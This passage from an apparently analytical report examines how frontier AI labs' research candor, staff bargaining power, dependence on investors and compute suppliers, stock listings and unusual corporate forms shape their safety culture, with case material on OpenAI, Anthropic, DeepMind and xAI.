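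Because scientists and engineers share a job title, outsiders also can't tell from titles whether a lab has gone from mostly scientists to mostly engineers.

### Candor about risk

Candor about risk is the willingness to report findings that reflect badly on one's employer or its products. It can conflict with a company's interests even when no trade secret is involved. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind refused to publish some papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models and others that compared Gemini unfavorably with its competitors. Withholding the unfavorable comparisons protects a reputation rather than know-how, and it deprives customers of information they would want.

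A lab could release figures on its internal reviews to show whether it holds back papers mainly to protect its methods or its image. If it approves papers that reflect badly on its products as quickly and as often as favorable ones, it is probably protecting its methods. If the unfavorable papers take longer to approve, even when they contain no technical secrets, the lab has become less candid.

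The best-documented dispute at OpenAI is about economic research. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Four anonymous sources said this had contributed to at least two departures, according to the part of the report reproduced in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, described in a parting message to colleagues a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a de facto advocacy arm for the company. He then joined METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light*.

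OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in an internal memo that the company should build solutions as well as raise problems. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but it changes the researchers' job. An academic economist can publish a finding that AI will eliminate many jobs and leave the remedy to others. If OpenAI's economists must propose a remedy before publishing, some findings will be delayed or never published.

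The dispute has precedents. Before OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023, he had criticized Helen Toner, a board member, over a paper that compared the company's approach to safety unfavorably with Anthropic's. *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI* quotes the policy researcher, who left in 2024, as wanting "more of an ability to publish freely and more independence". OpenAI offered to support his work after he left, which suggests that the break was not bitter and that the company did not want to silence him.

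Fortune (2024) reported that when OpenAI disbanded Brundage's team, its economic researchers moved to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google was making a similar change in 2026, moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs, the department that handles relations with governments. Neither move restricts what anyone may write, but a manager whose job is to present the company well has a stronger reason to soften a finding than a research manager does. The evidence for harm at Google is still weak, because Blueprint for Free Speech campaigns for whistleblowers and reports fears about the move rather than its effects.

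DeepMind's employment contracts restrict what staff can say more directly. *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation which found that some British staff had signed clauses forbidding them to criticize the company for life. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in October 2026 over Google's military work and told the BBC that she had decided to ignore the ban. Colleagues then checked their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion, and some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*, as *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) also reports.

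Google told staff that it doesn't apply the ban in their contracts to former employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes a spokesperson who said the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". In new contracts the ban ends when employment does, but in old ones it continues. British law protects some public-interest disclosures whatever a contract says. One employee replied that if Google can't enforce the clause, its purpose must be to intimidate.

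The protest suggests that some DeepMind staff still held to the norm of candor, since people rarely object to losing a freedom they don't value. It is unclear how many of their colleagues share it. Dozens of people would be around 1% of DeepMind's employees, although they must be a larger share of the employees with such contracts.

Founding norms normally depend on veterans, but the change in contracts at DeepMind also reverses the usual effect of growth. The newest British staff will be freer to speak after they leave than the veterans who trained them. As newcomers replace veterans, the company will have more potential critics who are not restrained by a contract.

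At Anthropic, the clearest sign of candor is Evan Hubinger's public agreement with much of what Jacob Coxon said when he resigned. A senior manager can take that risk more easily than a junior researcher, so Hubinger's example doesn't show how safe others feel. Someone with less standing may fear dismissal. Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel* reports that a DeepMind research engineer is suing Google over a dismissal that, the engineer says, followed criticism of the company's military sales on internal forums, in emails and on flyers. The claim concerns the use of AI in war, not the safety of models, but employees who hear about it may conclude that any criticism of their employer is risky.

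### What can scarce researchers demand?

The labs compete fiercely for a small number of researchers, so those researchers should be able to insist on the norms they care about. Alex Turner tested this at DeepMind in 2026. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes how he campaigned unsuccessfully for several months against a military contract. Few employees of a company that size get as far as he did. A reader's comment under *Why I left Google DeepMind*, his longer account, notes that he at least exchanged a message with Demis Hassabis and spoke with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists.

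Turner concluded early on that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that talent in AI is "top-heavy" and that a few people who are hard to replace drive each team. If he is right, forecasters can learn little from how scarce talent is on average, because a norm is safe when those few people will defend it, and everyone else's views matter much less. However, his campaign is a hard test of researchers' influence because it concerned a government contract, which involves more money and political pressure than a decision about a paper.

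Bargaining power also depends on what other employers offer. A researcher can credibly threaten to leave for a higher salary, because a competitor will probably pay it. A threat to leave for a lab that publishes everything is much weaker if every leading lab keeps its best methods secret. Competition between labs therefore improves pay and access to computing power, which rivals can match or beat, but does little for openness, which all of them have reasons to limit. Researchers may keep their full bargaining power but use it for something other than research norms.

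A scientist can have scientific reasons to accept limits on publishing. Someone who wants to understand how very large models learn may do better science with 10,000 chips and no right to publish than with 10 chips and complete freedom. Computing power and openness both help that researcher's work, but only companies have enough computing power for it.

Contracts weaken researchers' position further in Britain. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that DeepMind can bar some senior staff from working for a competitor for a year after they quit, while keeping them on full pay. "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" one former employee asked. Such clauses are unenforceable in California, and TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* says some DeepMind staff had considered moving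 there.

The difference allows a rough test. If bargaining power protects research norms, DeepMind's teams in California should get papers approved faster and criticize the company more openly than London teams working on similar problems. The problems need to be similar because a team close to Gemini will face more secrecy in either location.

### Where the comparison with other scientists fails

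Most research on scientists in industry covers people with doctorates, often in biology. Many technical employees at AI labs are engineers who came from other technology companies, where secrecy about unreleased products is normal and managers set many of the goals. Their professional norms concern whether the system works, so they lose little under a publication ban. Stern's findings on biologists are a reasonable guide to how a lab's research scientists will react to new rules, but a poor one for its technical staff as a whole.

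Patents also gave biologists' employers a way to allow publication, since a drug company can patent a molecule and then let its scientists describe it. An AI lab's advantage often lies in many small choices about data and training, which competitors could copy without anyone noticing. The labs therefore have more to lose from publishing than most of the companies in the earlier studies.

The largest difference is in equipment. A biologist who disliked a company's rules could often return to a university and carry on with similar work, but a researcher who trains frontier models can't, because no university has comparable computing power. Many of the peers whose approval counts most now work at the labs too. They can learn who did good work from colleagues who change jobs, so a scientist can build a strong reputation while publishing little.

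Economists, policy researchers and people who test finished models can do much of their work at a nonprofit, as Brundage and Cunningham did. They are also the people most likely to produce findings that embarrass a lab. They give up less of their research by leaving than specialists in training models do, so a lab that restricts candor may lose them first. Two departures are too few to establish a pattern, and both became known because journalists chose to report them. A better test would follow everyone in such teams for several years and record whether those who left had recently had a paper delayed or refused.

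## What does dependence on investors and computing suppliers do to a lab's culture?

Researchers who train very large models put up with the labs' restrictions partly because no university has the computing power they need. The labs similarly depend on a few companies for chips and data centers, and on investors for much of the money to pay for them. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Ordinary startups also change to please their investors, but few have depended this heavily on such a small group of investors and suppliers.

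Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that an organization adapts to the demands of whoever controls the resources it needs to survive, a theory known as resource dependence. How much it adapts depends on how badly it needs the resource, how much say the supplier has over who gets it and on what terms, and how easily the organization could find another source. Managers try to reduce their dependence by adding suppliers, signing long contracts or giving a supplier a stake in their success. Dependence can also be mutual, since a cloud company that has built data centers for one large customer can't easily afford to lose that customer.

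### From a contract to a norm

The theory predicts what an organization will do, but forecasting culture also requires explaining how an outside demand becomes something staff believe. One plausible path starts with the terms of a contract and doesn't require an investor to ask anyone to be less careful. Suppose a lab agrees to pay for a data center whether or not it uses it. The finance department works out how much revenue the lab needs to make the payments and sets a target. Managers then give engineers and chips first to the products most likely to meet it. People on those teams have impressive results to show at promotion time, so they become the managers who hire and assess the next group. After a few years, newcomers notice that colleagues who launch on time do well, and conclude that good work means launching on time.

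Two studies of departments at a large US state university, published by Pfeffer and Salancik in 1974, support the idea that outside money shifts influence inside an organization. A department's influence was most closely tied to the outside grants and contracts it brought in, and influential departments got a larger share of the budget than their student numbers could explain. At a lab, the equivalents would be the product and sales teams that bring in revenue. Professors have more job security than almost anyone at a lab, so if outside money shifted influence among them, it could well do the same at a lab.

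On this path, budgets change before beliefs do, so forecasters can get early warning of a change in norms by watching where a lab sends its chips and engineers and whom it promotes. Leaders can interrupt the path, for example by reserving computing power for safety research or by promoting people who find problems before a launch. The evidence from the labs is good on contracts, patchy on the allocation of staff and chips, and almost nonexistent on promotions.

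### What happened in biotechnology and space

Small biotechnology firms need large sums of money years before they have anything to sell. In 2003 Josh Lerner, Hilary Shane and Alexander Tsai published a study of 200 research alliances that such firms signed with larger companies between 1980 and 1995. When the small firms could raise little money on the stock market, they relied more on alliances and were more likely to give the larger partner most of the control. Alliances with those terms were significantly less successful. The partners were also unusually likely to renegotiate them if funding later became easier to find.

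Weaker firms may have been the ones forced to sign in bad years, which would explain part of the poor results. But the terms were renegotiated once the small firms had a choice, which suggests that the original terms reflected a lack of alternatives.

OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft followed a similar course. In 2019, when OpenAI had no popular product, Microsoft invested $1 billion and became its exclusive cloud provider. By October 2025, many companies wanted to supply OpenAI, and Microsoft gave up its remaining right to be offered new computing contracts first. This left OpenAI free to choose other suppliers, but in return it promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

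*Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) used 25 years of data on corporate investments in five US technology industries to study why startups take money from large corporations that might copy their technology. Startups took the risk when they needed a lot of money or manufacturing capacity, which established companies were best placed to provide, and when they could protect themselves through secrecy or by waiting until a later stage to accept the investment. Computing power is a similar resource, which helps explain why Anthropic accepted investment from Google, a direct competitor. The secrecy that protects a startup from such an investor also affects its culture, so dependence on corporate investors may have contributed to the labs' growing reluctance to publish.

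Neither study measured norms, but a case from the space industry comes closer. SpaceX had failed to reach orbit three times and was nearly out of money when it succeeded in September 2008. That December, NASA awarded the company $1.6 billion for cargo flights to the International Space Station, followed in 2014 by $2.6 billion for a capsule to carry astronauts. SpaceX had wanted the capsule to land on its own engines, but Musk dropped the plan in 2017, saying it would have taken a tremendous effort to show that the method was safe enough for a crew. In 2018 NASA ordered a review of workplace safety culture at SpaceX and at Boeing, which was building a competing capsule.

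Depending on NASA, a customer that cared about safety, seems to have made SpaceX more cautious in at least one design. Boeing also depended on NASA, yet software errors kept its capsule from reaching the International Space Station on its first test flight in December 2019. A NASA manager later acknowledged that the agency had watched Boeing's software less closely because it was concentrating on SpaceX's unfamiliar methods. A customer's influence therefore depends on which parts of the work it checks, as well as on its priorities.

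The labs' business customers want reliable and secure products. A bank that uses Claude has good reason to care whether the model leaks data, but much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model could escape human control. Commercial dependence should therefore protect norms about reliability and security better than norms about studying loss of control.

### What Anthropic owes

Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, out of $141.1 billion raised since its founding, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post on the company's registration filing. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year, so it no longer needed investors to cover its running costs.

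Anthropic depended heavily on three cloud companies. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, reports that nearly 50% of its first-half revenue, or about $8 billion, came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three also invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with it. Anthropic has to pay them minimum sums whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts these minimums at $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

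Journalists and analysts give very different totals for Anthropic's computing commitments. The October 26 filing left the overall total blank, and its separate measures overlap, as Global Data Center Hub explains. At the end of June, Anthropic had minimum purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion and leases worth about $321.4 billion that had not yet started. Agreements after June added about $245 billion. The first two amounts come to $587 billion, and all three come to $832 billion. The two best-known totals, $637 billion and about $800 billion, fall between these sums, presumably because their compilers included different agreements and handled the overlaps differently.

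A draft that Anthropic prepared in June gives a lower figure of $518 billion. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic either couldn't cancel the contracts behind 80% of that sum or had to pay even if it didn't use the capacity. The newest and highest total, $900.9 billion, is in *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers an amendment of November 10.

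| Total | Version of the filing | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | June draft | Planned spending on computing over a decade | Deutscher |
| $637 billion | October 26 | Computing commitments | Fried |
| About $800 billion | October 26 | Computing deals, added up by supplier | Parekh |
| $900.9 billion | November 10 amendment | Purchase and lease obligations through 2045, mostly for computing | EconoTimes |

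The timing of the payments matters more for culture than the total, because it determines how much revenue managers need and when. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, out of $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. The remainder averages about $117 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, so its revenue has to rise by more than 70% to match that average.

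Revenue rose by about 47% in the third quarter, so the company could reach that level fairly soon. But its customers have made few commitments. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that they can leave at any time, while the computing bills are fixed. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, a computing supplier that also owns the competing lab xAI, could reach $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, according to Fried.

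### OpenAI still needs investors

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Revenue therefore covered only 48% of its adjusted operating costs, which were about $20.9 billion. Anthropic's operating loss in the same quarter was $567 million. The two companies count sales through partners differently, which exaggerates Anthropic's lead in revenue but shouldn't much affect the comparison of losses. In November, OpenAI was raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off any stock market listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*).

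OpenAI has already dropped one stated principle in its search for revenue. In February 2026 it began showing ads in ChatGPT, which Sam Altman had previously called "unsettling" and a "last resort" (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). By August the ads were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of the $50 billion a year OpenAI was earning by the end of September. Financial need is the obvious explanation, though OpenAI may also have wanted to earn something from people who would never subscribe. The reversal was a change in policy, and it would also show a change in culture if employees who once objected to ads had come to regard them as normal.

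If resource dependence theory is right, OpenAI should respond most to whatever persuades investors to keep funding it, such as fast growth in users and revenue. Anthropic should respond more to large business customers and the three cloud companies, so norms that customers dislike, such as strict limits on how they may use a model, should come under more pressure at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

If Anthropic is slow to cut off customers who break its policies or terms of service, its norms may have given way to its need for revenue. According to Fried, the company estimated in its filing that such customers provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $2 billion. But some outside experts think that much of this money came from competitors who were querying Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them, so its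 treatment of other violators would reveal more about its norms.

### Computing power as a budget

Labs divide computing power among their teams like a budget, because nearly every team wants more than it can get. Anthropic told investors that customers have consistently wanted more computing power than the company had. A chip that runs a safety experiment could therefore have served a paying customer instead.

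Parekh's figures give a rough idea of how the price of that choice has changed. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. Each dollar of computing power therefore brought in about 40 cents at first and about $2.08 later. If a team had used $1 million of computing power for safety research, the company would have given up about $400,000 of revenue in early 2025 and about $2.1 million in mid-2026.

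These are averages, and they include chips that were training new models and not yet earning anything. The trend still matters because the more successful a lab's products are, the more revenue it gives up for the same amount of safety research. A lab could therefore come under growing pressure to do less safety research even if its view of safety never changed.

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, to the problem its superalignment team was working on. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI dissolved the team that same month, ten months into the four-year period.

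The promise to give safety 20% of the computing capacity "secured to date" was weakly worded from the beginning, because it offered a share of a fixed amount. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since said the company had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If "secured to date" meant the capacity of 2023, the promised 20% was 0.04 gigawatts, which would have been about 2% of the total two years later. A company could keep such a promise in full while the share of its resources devoted to safety shrank rapidly. A promise of a fixed share of current capacity, with a figure published each year, would be much harder to erode.

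The order of events at OpenAI is consistent with budgets shaping norms, since the safety team was already short of chips when its leaders resigned. However, chips were scarce throughout the company after ChatGPT's success, and managers probably turned down requests from product teams too. Only chip allocation figures for every team could show whether safety researchers did worse than their colleagues.

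*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards for an indefinite period. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. A hundred people is only about 2% of the company, but probably a much larger share of those who can build frontier models.

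The transfers of senior leaders may matter most, since ambitious employees will notice whether those leaders' careers suffer. Some of the new work also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, particularly making its models harder to steal. The transfers will be better evidence of lasting priorities if the people who moved are still doing safety work after the next two major releases.

### Does having many backers free a lab?

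So many investors have wanted to fund the leading labs that the labs may not have to obey any of them. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, a company with many alternatives is much less dependent, and the biotechnology study found that small firms gave up more control when money was scarce. Anthropic also runs its models on chips from four companies, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that strategic business partners hold most of its non-voting shares.

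Anthropic also has a large reserve. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to net about $117 billion from its listing and a concurrent private share sale. Together with the cash it held in June, that would cover its purchase and lease obligations for about two and a half years if it had no revenue and no other costs. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can pay its bills even if demand disappoints. A company with this much money can afford to turn down a customer or annoy a shareholder.

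Having many backers protects a lab well against a demand from only one of them, but poorly against a demand they share. Seven technology companies took part in Anthropic's private share sale, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. They compete with one another, but most of them gain when Anthropic uses more chips. If Anthropic replaced one of these companies with another, it would face much the same preference for growth.

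Suppliers' money also tends to come with conditions. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as Anthropic received and deployed AMD's chips. Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic, has offered to finance part of the rent, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares in November. Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, but that this isn't evidence that any supplier has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

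Google and Amazon would also hurt themselves by cutting Anthropic off. They owned about 13% and 15% of it after the listing, and both expect it to pay them more than $100 billion. The theory suggests this mutual dependence should make open threats rare. The dependence does less to stop managers from gradually setting targets that suit everyone who provides money.

Labs also depend on skilled people, which can encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says that those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He has an interest in believing this, and the effect depends on what recruits want. If more of them come for the stock, competition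 for staff will do less to protect safety norms.

Plentiful capital has probably made the leading labs less dependent on any one backer but more dependent on growth, because of the spending commitments they have signed. If so, their norms will be most at risk when funding becomes scarce, because they will still have to meet those commitments but will no longer have other backers to turn to. OpenAI would be affected first, since customers pay for less than half of its costs.

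### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders on general matters, so they can't vote out the management. They can still influence the company by selling their shares, because a lower price makes raising money more expensive and reduces employees' wealth.

Anthropic's employees hold an estimated $232 billion in stock, an average of about $44 million each, according to NPR. The holdings are uneven, with at least 400 early hires having $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee more than $4 million on paper. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that safety decisions that hurt profits would affect the share price, which would give investors reason to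 pressure the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the new wealth to raise "the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" inside the company.

Employees with nearly all their wealth in the company lose money if their objection delays a launch and the share price falls. Anthropic staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, so most of their wealth was still in the company's shares. As they sell more, the financial pressure on them should ease, but they will also have less reason to stay.

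Research on earlier stock market listings gives reason for concern about those departures. Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015) compared companies that went public with companies that filed to do so and then withdrew. Companies often withdraw because the market has fallen, which has little to do with the quality of their research, so Bernstein could use market movements to isolate the effect of going public. After listing, the quality of companies' own inventions declined. Skilled inventors left and those who stayed became less productive, though the companies also attracted new inventors and bought technology from outside. This is stronger evidence for selective exit than the Stanford project's, but it concerns inventors and patents rather than safety norms.

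Quarterly reports may also give revenue targets more influence over everyday decisions. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed more than 400 financial executives, and about 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, to meet an earnings target. A safety experiment with no deadline is similarly easy to postpone. Anthropic's founders should find it easier to ignore a bad quarter than those executives, who mostly worked for companies whose shareholders could vote them out. Lower-level managers don't have the founders' protection, and their bonuses and promotions may depend on quarterly results.

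Investors also affect how a company describes itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the registration filing played down both the danger of advanced AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also took it to mean that Anthropic wouldn't slow down unless its competitors did. About a month later, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, without waiting for anyone else. The filing was therefore a poor guide to what the company's leaders would do. But investors who relied on it when buying shares have more reason to complain if safety becomes expensive.

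Shareholders didn't complain about the six-week delay. The shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. This is weak evidence that shareholders reward caution, because weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in defeating encryption may have moved the price. The delay was also short, and it affected a model that had no customers yet.

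A better test would be a delay that costs Anthropic a lot of revenue in a quarter when its growth is already disappointing. If the shares fall and the company still waits just as long the next time it finds a similar problem, its founders' control will have protected the norm. If the next delay is shorter, the share price will have influenced the company even though shareholders didn't vote for the change.

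## Do unusual corporate forms protect a lab's culture?

A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of its board, and a nonprofit foundation can replace OpenAI's whole board. Few startups have arrangements like these, so they are a plausible reason to expect the labs' founding norms to survive growth. But a corporate form determines who may make a few large decisions, and culture is mostly what thousands of employees do without asking the board. Even a large decision can be reversed, as when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and the staff and Microsoft forced them to take him back within five days.

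### Who holds power at each lab

In an ordinary US company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. The directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, who can sue if directors breach those duties.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires directors of such a corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Only shareholders can sue over that balance, and at a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts normally accept any informed and reasonable decision by directors with no personal stake in it. The form therefore legally protects directors who order a costly delay but doesn't require them to order one.

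| Lab | Who elects the board | Who can remove the chief executive | What directors must serve | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors | The nonprofit's board | The charitable mission | State attorneys general |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | A balance of shareholders, affected people and the mission | Large shareholders, and attorneys general through the Foundation |
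| Anthropic since November 2026 | A trust elects four directors, and a shareholder vote that the founders control elects three | A majority of the board | A balance of shareholders, affected people and the mission | Shareholders with enough stock |
| xAI and Google DeepMind | No independent board | The parent company | The parent's shareholders | The parent's shareholders |

### OpenAI's nonprofit

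When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge. Only a minority of the directors could own a stake in the new arm, and those who did couldn't vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission. OpenAI also capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and raised no objection once the plan kept the nonprofit in control (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets, signed a separate agreement with OpenAI (California Department of Justice, 2025). Public officials therefore preserved an arrangement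 that OpenAI's leaders had wanted to drop. Elon Musk, an early donor, also sought enforcement through a lawsuit, but a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026.

OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalization replaced capped profits with ordinary shares. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. The Foundation received 26% of the shares, Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a safety committee at the Foundation can stop a product's release.

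But the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also joined the company's board. Only Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, did not, and OpenAI promised that a second director would leave the company's board within a year. If the Foundation ever has to overrule the company, most of its directors will have to overrule a board they also sit on.

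The Foundation also gains when the company grows. Besides its shares, it has a right to significantly more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which takes growth of about 17% a year. OpenAI presents this as a way to align the mission with commercial success, but it also means the Foundation would lose wealth if its safety committee stopped a major release. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* makes a similar criticism, arguing that the nonprofit used to be free of profit pressure, at least in theory.

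### Anthropic's trust, founders and employees

Anthropic divides control among three groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the general vote, which is enough to elect the other three directors. Other employees receive Class E shares, which carry votes on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

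The founders' control doesn't depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Their combined stake would fall from roughly 10% of the company to about 2%, but they would still have a majority of the general vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the special share, however, its votes follow those of the ordinary shares. Seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains, but six could split three to three. Other shareholders would then decide, so the special share protects a norm of caution only while most of the founders agree on it.

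The trust's majority on the board is weaker than it looks. Zinner explains that filling one of its four seats requires additional approval, so the trust can fill only three of the seven by itself. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). During those months, the trust's directors could at most have tied a vote, and the chief executive normally broke ties. The trustees also have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They influence the company mainly through the directors they choose.

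Before the listing, a large majority of investors could dismiss the trust, though Anthropic hadn't published the exact terms. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an earlier online forum post, argued that the company probably kept the terms private because they would look bad. Mowshowitz reads the registration filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust under the new structure. If he is right, Anthropic's employees now have a formal part in deciding whether the trust keeps its power.

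Many employees could also sue the directors. Delaware law requires $2 million in stock for a suit over how directors balance interests, and the average employee's stock is worth many times that. A worried engineer who owned enough shares outright could therefore sue without outside backers. Winning would be much harder because courts readily defer to directors. The threat might still matter, since a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents.

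### xAI and Google DeepMind

Musk registered xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. Outsiders didn't notice that the company had given up this status until August 2025, when CNBC reported that it had done so by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public purpose. Musk controlled xAI before and after the change, so it probably made little difference to how people worked there. But it shows how easily a company can drop the status when nobody outside has to approve, whereas OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its plans.

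Google DeepMind never obtained an unusual corporate form. According to a 2021 Wall Street Journal report, its founders spent years asking for a legal structure like a nonprofit's because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year.

One of the founders' norms survived anyway among some of DeepMind's staff, who had no power to make Google follow it. When Google bought the lab in 2014, the founders secured a promise that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military purposes. Ten years later, around 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. The lab had fewer than 100 staff when Google bought it, so most of those who signed must have joined later and either brought the norm with them or learned it there. But the letter didn't change Google's policy, and neither did Alex Turner's campaign in 2026.

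### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI had the opposite problem, since its directors had the power but not the staff's support. On Friday, November 17, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving almost no details. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four who had dismissed him kept a seat.

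No court or shareholder overturned the OpenAI board's decision to dismiss Sam Altman, so the nonprofit's legal authority worked as designed. The dismissal failed because the board couldn't make employees work for a new chief executive. Threats to resign are usually weak because employees have to find new jobs individually. Microsoft removed that obstacle by offering jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

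The staff had a large financial interest in Altman's return. OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from early that year, and the crisis put the sale at risk. But many employees also admired Altman, and nearly all were angry at a board that wouldn't explain itself. Some may have signed because their colleagues could see who hadn't. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed too. Money, loyalty and peer pressure were all reasons to sign, so it's impossible to tell from the signatures which mattered most.

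Rapid hiring may have contributed. OpenAI had grown from 375 people in February to about 770. At its usual rate of departures, about 320 of those 375 veterans would have remained, so about 58% of the staff would have joined within nine months, during the boom that followed ChatGPT. But newcomers alone can't explain the result, because even if everyone who refused to sign was a veteran, more than three quarters of the veterans signed.

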